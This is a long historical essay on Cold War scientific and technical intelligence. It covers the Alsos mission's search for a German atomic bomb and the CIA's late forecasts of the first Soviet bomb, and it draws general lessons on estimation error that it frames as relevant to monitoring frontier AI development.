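# Cold War intelligence on Soviet weapons and its lessons for monitoring AI

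## What is scientific and technical intelligence?

Scientific and technical intelligence is the collection and analysis of information about another state's research, technology and weapons. Governments want it because weapons take years to develop, and a government that waits until a rival's missile is in service has little time to respond. Between 1943 and the 1980s, American officers and scientists used it to estimate how far Germany, and then the Soviet Union, had got with atomic bombs, bombers and missiles. Soviet analysts faced the same problem in assessing American weapons.

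People in the field disagree about how much scientific and technical intelligence covers. *An Inflection Point for Scientific and Technical Intelligence* (Holmes and Greenlee, 2018) compares a narrow definition with broader ones. The narrow one, from the Pentagon's manual on intelligence, Joint Publication 2-0, centres on the capabilities and vulnerabilities of weapon systems and the research behind them. An interagency Scientific Intelligence Committee that dates from 1949 used a much broader definition, which included the discovery of new scientific principles that might one day affect American security. R. V. Jones, the British physicist whom many regard as the father of the field, spoke of a "constant vigil for new applications of science to warfare by the enemy". The broader work is harder because a laboratory result that may or may not become a weapon gives analysts much less to measure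 than a missile on its pad.

### Four questions that estimators confused

A minister who asks how far a rival has got with a missile may want to know any of these:

- What does the rival know how to build?
- What could it produce?
- What has it deployed?
- What does it intend?

A successful test flight shows that the rival's engineers have the know-how to make at least one missile that works at least once. It shows nothing about production, which depends on factory space, trained workers and scarce materials. Production capacity is only the upper limit on output, since a plant that can make ten missiles a month may be making one.

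Deployment means weapons are at their bases, with crews, ready for use. Even here, estimators need a convention for setting the date. The Americans dated a new Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM, a land-based missile able to reach another continent) from its "initial operational capability", which they defined as ten launchers. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, calls the number arbitrary. A threshold of one launcher, or of fifty, would have given a different date for the same Soviet deployment.

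Intentions include how many weapons leaders plan to buy and whether and in what circumstances they would use them. According to Garthoff, a former CIA estimator, virtually all collection and analysis focused on capabilities. Analysts also judged intentions constantly, but they more often assumed what those intentions were than argued for their conclusions.

Each of these questions needs its own evidence, but it is tempting to treat an answer to one as an answer to the others, usually by inferring a deployed force from a test. *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020) summarises a 1957 report in which the interagency committee on missile intelligence admitted to three separate gaps: it had little technical information on Soviet missiles, almost no data on the factories and only fragments on how Soviet forces meant to use the weapons.

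### From a trace to a judgment

Collectors look for signatures, which are physical or documentary traces of a programme that an outsider can observe, such as fallout, a launch site or a power line. They mostly had to observe Soviet programmes from far away. Smith, in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, describes police states that restricted travel and contact with foreigners and had modern air defences, which made traditional spies and ordinary reconnaissance aircraft hard to use.

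Agents, defectors and returning workers can explain what a building is for and who runs it, but they know only the part of a programme they saw. David gives the example of German specialists who had worked on missiles in the Soviet Union. They named scientists and sites to their interrogators, but could say nothing about the missiles Soviet engineers were developing without them. Captured papers record what a programme's own staff believed, up to the day of capture. Open publications such as journals, newspapers and broadcasts cost little to collect, though in a closed society censors review them before release.

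Intercepted signals include radio traffic between ground stations, which can reveal construction work or a practice countdown, and telemetry, the measurements (temperature, acceleration, propellant level and so on) that a missile under test radios to its engineers. Smith explains that the Soviet designer knew which sensor each trace came from, while the American analyst had to work this out for hundreds of unlabelled traces. Radar tracks the missile's flight without needing any signal from it, and analysts compute the missile's range from its path.

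Overhead reconnaissance, the photography of foreign territory from aircraft or satellites, shows the location and size of test ranges, factories and bases, but not what happens inside buildings. Scientists can test physical samples, such as radioactive dust or a piece of foreign equipment, in a laboratory.

The access collectors need depends on what data analysts need. Collectors can pick up some signals from thousands of miles away, but other facts require a person inside the plant. The amount of data collected is also a poor guide to its value. Smith cites a 1969 internal study of electronic signals in which 94 percent of the material collected was used to map radars and similar equipment, and only 5 percent led to reports of scientific or technical value.

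Analysts then have to go beyond the evidence. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes judgment as what analysts use to fill gaps in their knowledge, always with a leap from the known into the uncertain. More data does not reliably reduce the need for judgment. Smith notes that the agencies agreed in 1959 on a survey of what Soviet missiles could do, but by 1964 they were disputing both the capabilities of ICBMs and the number of sites. He attributes this mainly to their having more data, which they could interpret in more ways.

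### How an NIE comes about

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is a formal joint judgment by the US intelligence agencies. An agency that disagrees records its dissent in a footnote. Ford's *Estimative Intelligence* ranks the NIE as the most authoritative analytic product of American intelligence. The series began in November 1950.

In the Cold War, a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) usually started with a request, often from the president's National Security Council. A Board of National Estimates at the CIA wrote terms of reference, which set out the important questions whether or not anyone could answer them. The State Department, the armed services and others sent in contributions. A small CIA staff turned these into a draft, which agency representatives then argued over paragraph by paragraph. Finally, the agency chiefs met under the Director of Central Intelligence, who headed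 the CIA and issued the estimate in his own name. An ordinary NIE took six to eight weeks, but the big papers on Soviet forces often took six to eight months. *A Crucial Estimate Relived* says a thousand or more people contributed to any major estimate, knowingly or not.

The other chiefs could not outvote the Director, so even a view shared by three agencies went into a footnote if he rejected it. Dissenters chose their own wording and could write at almost any length, though custom barred them from saying "I told you so" or questioning the sanity of those who supported the main text. Footnotes were allowed because requiring every agency to accept the whole text would have reduced it to platitudes, while forcing the Director's text on them would have led those who disagreed to lobby in private.

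One dissenter wanted his footnote of several hundred words to appear beside the conclusions at the front, where busy readers would see it. The chairman made him put a shorter version there and leave the full argument inside. Readers could learn from such a footnote that the agencies disagreed, but not which had the better evidence. Some dissents were driven more by a service's budget or mission than by the intelligence collected.

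Wording caused trouble even when everyone agreed on it. In 1951 an NIE described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When members of the Board compared notes, one took this to mean odds of about 80 to 20 in favour, another 20 to 80, and the rest fell in between. Sherman Kent, who soon became the Board's chairman, helped to draw up a table that matched words to odds, which became a convention but never a firm rule. Marchio describes most early efforts to improve analytic practice as limited and intermittent in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*. The current written standards came from reforms that followed a 2004 law.

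The agencies also tried to check how accurate their estimates had been, reviewing more than a hundred NIEs over almost three years from 1956. They could easily check the predicted date of a new weapon, but they could check much of the rest only against newer estimates, and they let the exercise lapse.

### One set of facts, three figures

Suppose a rival has a new long-range missile, and three estimators must estimate how many launchers it will have in two years. They accept the same facts. Photographs cover half of the territory where the missile could be deployed, and they show ten launchers. One factory assembles the missile, in a hall with room for four at a time. They don't know what is in the other half of the territory, how long assembly takes, or how many missiles the rival will use in tests and training.

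If each missile spends four months in the hall, the factory finishes one a month. At two months each, it finishes two a month, and at one month each, it finishes four a month.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers in the unphotographed half | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Launchers today | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Missiles finished per month | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Share that goes to new launchers | half | half | all |
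| Launchers added in two years | 12 | 24 | 96 |
| Launchers in two years | 22 | 44 | 126 |

The high estimate is almost six times the low one, and both are consistent with the agreed facts. They differ by 104 launchers, 84 of which come from assumptions about production and the rival's plans that analysts cannot settle with photographs of launchers.

### How estimates go wrong, and what the errors cost

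A worst-case estimate reports the most a rival could do as if it were the likely outcome. For the invented rival, "up to 126 launchers, if the factory runs at full speed and every missile goes to a base" is a fair statement, but "126 launchers in two years" is a worst-case estimate. Someone can turn the first into the second by copying the number into a speech and dropping the condition.

Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival shares one's own aims, methods or timetable. It can make an estimate too high or too low. When estimating a missile factory's output, an officer whose own air force would run the factory at full capacity will choose four missiles a month, while an engineer whose own firm needs four months to build each missile will choose one. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) attributes inflated American forecasts in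 the 1950s to analysts projecting their own preferences, and their own economic and technological means, onto the Soviet Union.

Politicization means distorting an intelligence judgment, or its public use, to suit a policy or an interest. A minister can politicize an estimate without changing its wording, by quoting only the 126 to argue for more missiles or only the 22 to argue for cuts. Pressure on the analysts themselves is harder to detect. Davis (2014), in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Analysts*, calls analysis "essentially a mental and social process", in which analysts have to coordinate with colleagues and satisfy the norms of their organisation. If that is right, an analyst may move towards the welcome answer without being ordered to.

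Estimators who leaned high did have a reason. An underestimate of the most threatening case could bring disaster and defeat, they thought, while an overestimate would only buy too much insurance. For a planner there is something in this. Suppose that each launcher too few in the plan costs nine times as much as each launcher too many. The plan with the lowest expected cost then prepares for the number that the rival has just one chance in ten of exceeding. (In general, if a shortfall costs U per launcher and a surplus costs O, the plan should be large enough with probability U/(U + O), here 9/10.)

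But this is a calculation about what to build, and it should start from honest odds. If the estimator has already raised the figure for safety's sake and the planner raises it again, the country spends money on the same safety margin twice. Garthoff similarly complains that nobody directly asked policymakers to choose between preparing for the most likely threat and preparing for the most dangerous one. The choice was theirs, but intelligence officers at times made it for them by hedging towards the worst plausible case.

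He also thinks the reasoning understated the harm an overestimate can do. It treated the size of Soviet forces as independent of American decisions, when Soviet leaders might build partly in response to what the United States built. On that view, an overestimate can not only waste money but also lead the other side to build some of the weapons that the estimators had wrongly expected.

### Terms for AI

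A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, on large amounts of data. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes. The calculation runs on AI chips, processors that can perform many of the necessary operations at once. A data centre is a building that houses large numbers of computers with their power supply and cooling. An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can run and test it. People who monitor AI look back to the Cold War because its analysts also had to judge a rival's fast-changing technology from outside, and because later evidence shows where they were right or wrong.

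## What did the Alsos mission find about the German bomb?

Germany's atomic programme was the first foreign one that American intelligence tried to measure. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb with British and Canadian help, took on the task. General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers had run the project since September 1942. In late 1943 he created the Alsos mission, a small team of soldiers and scientists, to follow the Allied armies through Europe and find out how far the Germans had got. A year later the team found that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one, but the American project continued.

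### Why the Allies feared a German lead

German scientists had a head start in the physics. Fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, was discovered in Otto Hahn's Berlin laboratory in 1938, and Werner Heisenberg was among the most admired physicists alive. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, many people thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead. According to HistoryNet, the Allies also knew that after their commandos and bombers damaged a heavy water plant in Norway, the Germans had quickly rebuilt it. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and slows neutrons, which helps natural uranium sustain a chain reaction in a reactor.

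All of this concerned what German scientists knew and what interested them, and none of it showed a bomb factory. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence on German work and asked for some in the same memo. He assumed that German physicists would do what he would do with the same knowledge, an assumption known as mirror-imaging. He seems to have believed his conclusion, but it also suited him because he wanted the American programme to speed up.

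The Germans knew much of what the Americans knew, but they thought a bomb would be harder to build. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, Hitler decided against a crash programme in the same month as Compton's memo. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the materials and workers. A decision not to build something leaves little for an outsider to observe. Preston (2017) describes Allied analysts piecing together fragments from many sources, and the Allies acting on fear of the worst case where information was missing.

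British intelligence read the fragments better. By the end of 1943 it had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere. It had a source inside Germany, the chemist Paul Rosbaud, who worked for a scientific publisher. It could follow Heisenberg's movements suspiciously easily for a man running a secret weapons project, and it saw no sign of industrial work on the necessary scale. (The Federation of American Scientists (1994) dates the British conclusion to the summer of 1943.)

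In January 1944 Groves wrote to Field Marshal John Dill, Britain's senior officer in Washington, that he agreed a German bomb was unlikely but that the British case rested on "indirect and negative evidence". The Germans reportedly had enough uranium, and their scientists had taken an early interest. Groves would not disregard the threat until someone explained away both facts. No outside observer could easily meet that standard, because it required proof that something did not exist.

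### Testing the air and the rivers

The Allies had several ways to check remotely. A Manhattan Project office in London interviewed refugee scientists, read German physics journals and listed the people and places worth watching. Aircraft photographed the uranium mines at Joachimsthal, in the German-annexed part of Czechoslovakia, and analysts estimated ore output from the size of the waste heaps. But mining ore is only an early step toward building a bomb.

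A reactor would have been a more telling find. Inside one, some of the uranium turns into plutonium, which can serve as the explosive in a bomb. Fission also produces xenon-133, a radioactive gas that hardly reacts with anything and so can escape into the air. Half of any quantity of it decays every five days or so, which means that xenon-133 over Germany would have to come from a recent source. Groves gave the physicist Luis Alvarez a week to propose a way of finding German reactors, and Alvarez designed instruments to collect air from aircraft over enemy territory. They detected nothing, according to the Department of Energy's *Luis Alvarez and the Manhattan Project*, because there was nothing to detect. (After the war American aircraft sampled the air again, for traces of a Soviet test.)

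The Americans also tested river water for radioactivity. A large reactor produces a lot of heat, and if its operators cool it with river water, traces of radioactive material may travel downstream. They found no sign of a reactor in the water either.

A clean air or water sample is evidence that no large reactor has run recently upwind or upstream of the sampling point. It is much weaker evidence against a small reactor, or one that has been idle for a month. It also can't rule out the other route to a bomb, which is to separate out U-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions easily, because that route needs no reactor.

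Suppose, as an invented example, that an analyst puts the chance that Germany has a working reactor at 25 percent and thinks the flights would detect such a reactor 60 percent of the time. If the flights detect nothing, she should lower her estimate to (0.25 × 0.4) / (0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75), or about 12 percent. That is a useful reduction, but nobody who feared a German bomb as much as Groves did would stop investigating at 12 percent.

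### From Naples to Strasbourg

Boris Pash, a former Manhattan Project security officer, commanded the mission. Army intelligence chose its name, and Groves was horrified to learn that *alsos* is Greek for "grove". He kept the name because changing it would have drawn attention.

In southern Italy the team learned a good deal about German rockets but almost nothing about atomic work. After Rome fell in June 1944, the team questioned the physicists Edoardo Amaldi and Gian-Carlo Wick there. In a memoir passage that appears in Isegoria's *Militant, at any event, after the armistice* (2025), Groves writes that the two physicists had no direct information about German fission research because the Germans had never asked them to work on it. The Italian interviews suggested that the German effort was not far advanced, but the evidence was too limited to confirm this.

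Samuel Goudsmit, a physicist from the University of Michigan, became the scientific head of a larger mission for western Europe. He spoke several European languages and had not worked on the bomb, so he could not give away its secrets if the Germans caught him. In Paris in August 1944 he questioned Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the French nuclear physicist, whose laboratory the Germans had used during the occupation. Joliot-Curie could name the visitors, several of whom the Allies already associated with the German nuclear project. Goudsmit learned who was involved and who had been in charge, but not what they had achieved.

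Clues from France and the Netherlands pointed to the university at Strasbourg. The mission got there on 25 November and found a nuclear laboratory in the grounds of the city hospital, where the physicists were trying to pass as medical staff. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg's, had fled but left papers in his office. The captured scientists would not talk, so Goudsmit and a colleague spent the evening reading the files. The Germans had not even begun to separate U-235, and Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and "was not likely to have one in any reasonable time".

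The Strasbourg papers were far better evidence than anything before them. The scientists had been writing to colleagues, so deception was unlikely, and the papers covered the most important step, producing bomb material. They also named the towns where the remaining work was being done. Mott (1948), in *Alsos*, a review of Goudsmit's book, calls Strasbourg the first certain proof, but notes that Goudsmit never says whether earlier evidence had already made a German bomb most unlikely. The British conclusion of 1943 suggests that it had, at least for anyone who would accept a probability.

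In December 1944 the German offensive in the Ardennes surprised Allied intelligence, and people began to doubt the Alsos findings too. The mission had to confirm that an unusually destructive V-2 rocket explosion near Antwerp had not been a small nuclear one. In March 1945 Groves arranged for 612 American bombers to attack a uranium-processing plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin. The next day he wrote that the Strasbourg evidence "tends to confirm our conclusion that the Germans are now behind us".

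### The ore and the reactor

One of Groves's two worries had been that Germany had a large supply of uranium, and it did. In September 1944, at the Antwerp offices of the mining company Union Minière, the mission learned that more than 1,000 tons of refined uranium had gone to Germany. In April 1945 the team traced the Belgian shipments to a plant at Stassfurt in central Germany and removed about 1,000 tons of ore and uranium compounds in 260 truckloads. But the two amounts are similar, so most of the uranium had probably never left storage.

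A few days later Pash's men reached Haigerloch, a small town in the south-west, ahead of the French troops due to occupy the area. They found Heisenberg's last experimental reactor in a rock cellar, without its fuel. They dug up 1.5 tons of uranium and three drums of heavy water in a nearby field and recovered a sealed drum of documents from a cesspool.

The Haigerloch reactor never sustained a chain reaction, which is what matters for making plutonium. Whether a reactor can do this depends on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. When k reaches 1, the reactor is critical and the chain reaction sustains itself. Below 1, each fission started by outside neutrons leads to 1/(1 − k) fissions in all (ten, if k is 0.9) before the chain dies out. Heisenberg's group measured a chain reaction below this critical point in the spring of 1945. American physicists had made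 a reactor go critical in Chicago in December 1942.

Historians generally describe the German programme as modest research on reactors that never reached production. Goudsmit told a Senate hearing much the same, with Time reporting him as saying that the Germans were still at an early experimental stage. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, writes that Heisenberg was "on the verge of building a bomb" when the Americans captured him. This can't be right, because a bomb needs kilograms of U-235 or plutonium, and Heisenberg had no plant to separate U-235 and no working reactor to make plutonium. Steury's only evidence is a footnote to the memoir of a CIA scientist, Henry Lowenhaupt. He makes the remark in passing, to argue that analysts should have taken the German specialists in Soviet service more seriously, and that argument may well hold without it.

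### What the Germans believed

From July 1945 to January 1946, the British held ten of the captured scientists, including Heisenberg and Hahn, at Farm Hall, an English country house fitted with hidden microphones. The recordings could add little to the physical evidence, but they are valuable for what the men said to one another when they heard about Hiroshima. Bernstein and Cassidy write in *Physics Today* that the physicists had thought they were far ahead of the Allies and at first could not believe the news. They had made the reverse of Compton's mistake by assuming that a bomb they had judged too difficult for themselves was too difficult for everyone else.

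The internees then claimed that they had deliberately not built a bomb, to keep Hitler from winning. Bernstein and Cassidy call this story self-serving. The Federation of American Scientists accepts a version of it, in which the physicists quietly agreed to play down the possibility of a bomb so that nobody would order them to make one. Their disbelief at the news is evidence against the idea that they knew how to build a bomb and refused, but some of them may still have been in no hurry. The dispute is about motive, and on either view the programme had got no further than the Haigerloch cellar.

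### Why the American project carried on

The project's leaders had largely stopped expecting a German bomb before Alsos reached Strasbourg. In February 1944 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told a few members of Congress that the United States was "probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was describing the race in the past tense. By then the leaders had other reasons for the project, so a document disproving the German threat could not remove their case for it.

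Japan was also a possible target for the bomb. As early as 1943 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told President Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if the intended target were Japan rather than Germany. The Soviet Union may have been another target. Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, finds this plausible but a little "too perfect". Rotblat did not publish the story until 1985.

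Germany had mattered more to the scientists. Rotblat told Makhijani that they never imagined using the bomb against Japan. This gave Groves a reason to keep the Strasbourg news quiet. In a comment on Wellerstein's post, Groves's biographer Stan Norris says that Groves became convinced there was no German bomb at the end of November or in early December 1944. Norris adds that Groves tried to limit the spread of the news to keep the scientists working. If Norris is right, Groves's guarded letter of March 1945 understated what he believed.

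Rotblat had doubted the German threat since his arrival in early 1944. In an interview for the National Security Archive, he says the American effort was so enormous, and still so far from finished, that he thought the Germans could hardly match it. But he could not rule out a shortcut, so he stayed. Late that year James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him of an intelligence report that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and within days Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers produced a file of spying allegations against him, but withdrew it when he showed that it was full of fabrications. They made him promise to say he was leaving for personal reasons, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

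Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown argues that Rotblat was also pushed to leave the project. According to Wellerstein's summary, Groves was then quarrelling with the British over French scientists on the project who wanted to see their former chief Joliot-Curie, by then a known Communist. It suited Chadwick to remove non-British citizens from his team. Both accounts can be true, and Rotblat warned that his account omitted personal matters.

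He later asked colleagues why they had stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right and would debate the bomb's use after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought the majority were content to let other people decide. According to the CERN Courier, few at Los Alamos raised the question, although it was common knowledge there that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb.

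The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article argues that better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4 percent of American national output in 1944. It also accepts that the scientists were right to press for the project given what they knew at the time. The argument is stronger for those scientists, some of whom might never have joined if they had had better intelligence, than for the people in charge. Groves had a correct British assessment of the German program by January 1944, ten months before the Alsos findings at Strasbourg, but he did not slow the project.

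## Why did the CIA expect the Soviet atomic bomb years too late?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA had circulated a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Many of the analysts behind that forecast came from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section, which moved to the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's forerunner, in early 1947. They had detailed information from a chemical plant in East Germany that implied a much bigger Soviet programme than they believed possible, but they did not change the date.

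### The estimates in order

The Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) was responsible for the national estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Its first attempt, in October 1946, was one paragraph in a general paper on Soviet weapons. ORE admitted that such forecasts were "at best educated guesswork".

| Estimate | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | some time between 1950 and 1953 |
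| December 1947 | 1951 | none given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

The middle of the range forecast in 1946 was around the start of 1952, a little over two years too late. In 1948 the analysts narrowed their forecast but made it less accurate, since the date they considered most probable was nearly four years too late.

The 1946 paper forecast when a Soviet bomb would reach "the stage of production". If that meant production in quantity, its range of dates was reasonable. According to Burr (2009), the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. But by 1948 the analysts were explicitly estimating when the first bomb would be completed.

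The CIA's analysts learned little between December 1947 and July 1948 to justify a narrower forecast. In December the agency wrote that it could not estimate a probable date for the first Soviet bomb. In July its Director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave President Truman one in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), while telling him that nothing received since December required a change in the argument. The memorandum made one important revision, a higher estimate of Soviet uranium reserves. The analysts therefore raised their forecast of the Soviet stockpile in 1955 (to at most 20 bombs if the first came in 1953, or 50 if it came in 1950), but they did not predict an earlier first bomb.

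The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's interagency estimate of July 1949, *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project*, kept both dates. The Soviets then tested their bomb, and on 9 September Hillenkoetter handed Truman a CIA report of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific, as Burr (2019) recounts in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*. The report listed an atomic explosion in Asia as the first possible cause. Yet on 20 September, three days before Truman announced the test, ORE issued a memorandum that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

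### A timetable from Chicago

Soviet security left the analysts with little direct evidence of progress. They had hoped to follow the programme through published papers, but by March 1948 CIA field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the Soviet Union. So the analysts based their estimates on industrial capacity, raw materials and the size of known plants.

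Henry Lowenhaupt, a scientist on the team, explains in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* how they turned this into dates. The Army engineers who ran his section were used to working out the minimum time a job would take and then judging how far it was likely to overrun.

The analysts based their earliest date for a Soviet bomb on the American project, which had taken about 31 months to get from the Chicago reactor of December 1942 to the first bomb test in July 1945. In June 1947 they thought the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor like the one in Chicago. Adding 31 months gives January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit" for a single Soviet bomb. They later dated the pilot reactor to mid- to late 1947, which fits their later minimum of mid-1950.

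The first Soviet reactor sustained a chain reaction in Moscow on 25 December 1946. Adding the time the Americans took to get from their first chain reaction to their first bomb test gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the actual Soviet test. Steury concludes that American experience did not offer a valid timeline for the Soviet programme, but as a minimum it was almost exactly right. The analysts assumed a starting date about half a year too late, which matters much less than the three-year gap between their earliest date for the bomb and their most probable one.

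### Uranium and export controls

The CIA expected Soviet delays mainly because of uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly on high-grade ore, containing 50 percent uranium or more, while the Soviets often had to use ore with 1 or 2 percent. An Anglo-American body, the Combined Development Trust, had quickly gained control of sources outside the United States.

The analysts also trusted export controls. From April 1946 the United States restricted equipment that might help in uranium production. Lowenhaupt recalls that the controls blocked an order for vacuum pumps placed by Amtorg, the Soviet trading organisation in New York. In March 1948 the analysts judged that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity because they lacked equipment, but they based this largely on the assumption that the controls were working. Steury thinks their belief that the Soviet Union was commercially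 isolated probably explains why the forecast slipped to 1953.

It is hard to tell how much the controls delayed the programme. Lowenhaupt calls the effect "problematical" and says the controls forced Soviet industry to make more kinds of goods itself. The controls also failed to stop some purchases. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes a group at Amtorg that bought about three million dollars' worth of goods in the late 1940s, apparently for the atomic programme. The goods included the machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium ore wastes.

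The figure for uranium reserves came from prewar geological surveys, which looked like hard scientific data but counted only the deposits geologists had found. Geologists had little reason to look for uranium before the war, when it had few uses. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals, but Western analysts had no direct evidence of them. Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet intelligence officer, has suggested that Soviet deception misled the analysts. Steury disagrees and attributes the analysts' confidence to the surveys.

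The analysts did consider foreign ore. A State Department note attached to the July 1949 estimate put Soviet production at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, including 470 to 700 tons from outside the country, mainly from Saxony and Czechoslovakia. According to the note, the Saxon deposits were expected to run out in about a year. Lowenhaupt later described the Soviet-run mining in East Germany as "vast".

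Even if the reserve figure had been right, it was a poor reason to expect the first bomb late. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. The analysts assumed that a reactor would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium per ton of uranium, so one such bomb needed the plutonium from 15 to 30 tons. A reactor of the size they assumed held about 100 tons, and in June 1947 they already credited the Soviets with 514 tons of uranium oxide. On these numbers, scarce ore limited how many bombs the Soviet Union could build far more than how soon it could build one. A more plausible obstacle was turning the ore into metal pure enough for a reactor, and the analysts had very good evidence about that step.

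### The calcium from Bitterfeld

In December 1946 a chemical engineer told Western intelligence in Berlin that the former I. G. Farben plant at Bitterfeld had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviets. He thought the calcium slowed something down in the production of atomic explosive. The analysts knew it was for converting uranium oxide into uranium metal, because the German wartime programme had used calcium that way.

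By mid-January 1947, British and American officers knew that the Soviets wanted 30 tons of calcium a month from the Bitterfeld plant, distilled for extra purity. American firms made only three to five tons a *year* for non-atomic purposes. During the war, Bitterfeld had made about five tons a month of less pure calcium for radio tubes, plus calcium alloys for railway bearings. The officers surveyed civilian uses to make sure the order was not a false lead, and found none that needed so much calcium of such purity.

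The chemistry shows what the order meant. One way to make uranium metal is to heat uranium tetrafluoride with calcium, which takes away the fluorine:

UF₄ + 2Ca → U + 2CaF₂

Each uranium atom needs two calcium atoms, including when the starting material is uranium dioxide. A uranium atom has a relative mass of about 238 and two calcium atoms about 80, so a ton of calcium can produce at most 238/80, or almost three, tons of uranium. Thirty tons of calcium could produce at most 89 tons. The analysts' figure of 60 tons a month is two-thirds of this limit, which leaves a good margin for calcium lost in distillation or used in excess.

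In June 1947 the analysts credited the Soviets with the 514 tons of oxide, equal to about 440 tons of metal, and another 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. At 60 tons a month, the oxide would last seven months, and the oxide and reserves together would last less than four years.

In their report of 1 June 1947, the analysts wrote that the calcium appeared to point to two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, but that estimated ore reserves could not support a project of this size. They concluded that the programme was going badly. They could instead have doubted the ore estimates, since Soviet planners presumably knew more about their own ore than American geologists did. The size of the calcium order was evidence that the planners expected to have enough uranium to use it.

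More evidence came in 1947, when an agent with access to the Bitterfeld records supplied shipping documents for three rail cars of calcium sent on 26 July to Elektrostal, a town east of Moscow. Nikolaus Riehl, a German specialist in uranium metal, was working there, and British intelligence had learned that uranium ore was going to the same town. An American laboratory tested samples of the calcium and found them pure enough for reactor work.

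In mid-1949 the estimates based on calcium and ore still disagreed, though by less. The Soviets had accumulated enough distilled calcium to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal, while their estimated ore supply was enough for probably 850 tons and possibly 1,320. The analysts again chose assumptions closer to the ore figure and allowed for one large reactor instead of two.

Analysts could learn a good deal about the scale of the programme from calcium production at Bitterfeld, but much less about its timing. Calcium could be stockpiled, and an order for 30 tons a month didn't prove that a factory was making 60 tons of uranium. The first Soviet production reactor had a power of 100 megawatts, less than the analysts had assumed.

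There were better clues to the date. In November 1946 the Soviets sent Bitterfeld purity requirements based on theory, and in February 1947 they replaced these with more realistic ones. According to Lowenhaupt, they could do this because their first reactor was already running. The analysts guessed instead that the new requirements came from measurements on a small mock-up, so they thought the programme was about six months less advanced than it was.

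The high purity requirements also pointed towards a reactor that used graphite to slow neutrons, because a heavy-water reactor can tolerate more impurities, but the analysts never drew this conclusion. By July 1949 they had definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme but not even a rumour of reactor-grade graphite. They did not rule out graphite, but calculated that the Soviets could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951 if they relied on heavy water alone. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, told Stalin in 1946 that his team had chosen graphite because it was quicker.

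The State Department note mentions one more clue, a newly completed chemical plant that appeared to be for extracting plutonium. The note gives two reasons for caution. The analysts might have misread the evidence, or the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to extract, as the Americans did during the war. The second reason is mirror-imaging, and here it made a nearly finished programme look like an early one.

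### Which explanation fits?

Lowenhaupt, who was on the team, blames hubris. He writes that nobody on it considered that the Soviets might be planning with full engineering information, or that the American estimate of their uranium might be too low. But hubris can't have been unique to his office. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee also relied on the shortage of uranium and expected the bomb too late, although its forecast of a bomb by January 1951 was much closer.

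Steury's explanation that scientists used to hard data were uncomfortable with reports from secret sources fits poorly with what they did. They welcomed the first report from Bitterfeld, interviewed some of the engineers twice, had samples tested and by 1948 were receiving monthly shipping statistics from a British agent. The report of June 1947 shows that ORE's analysts considered such material and overruled it, although Burr writes that ORE failed to consider it. The analysts believed what the agents reported about calcium, but when it conflicted with what geologists said about uranium, they sided with the geologists.

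Lack of attention at a higher level also contributed to the error. ORE wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet atomic programme. Its senior people were busy with the Berlin blockade and the Italian election. The specialists still produced regular status reports on the programme, but few outsiders had time to question a uranium figure.

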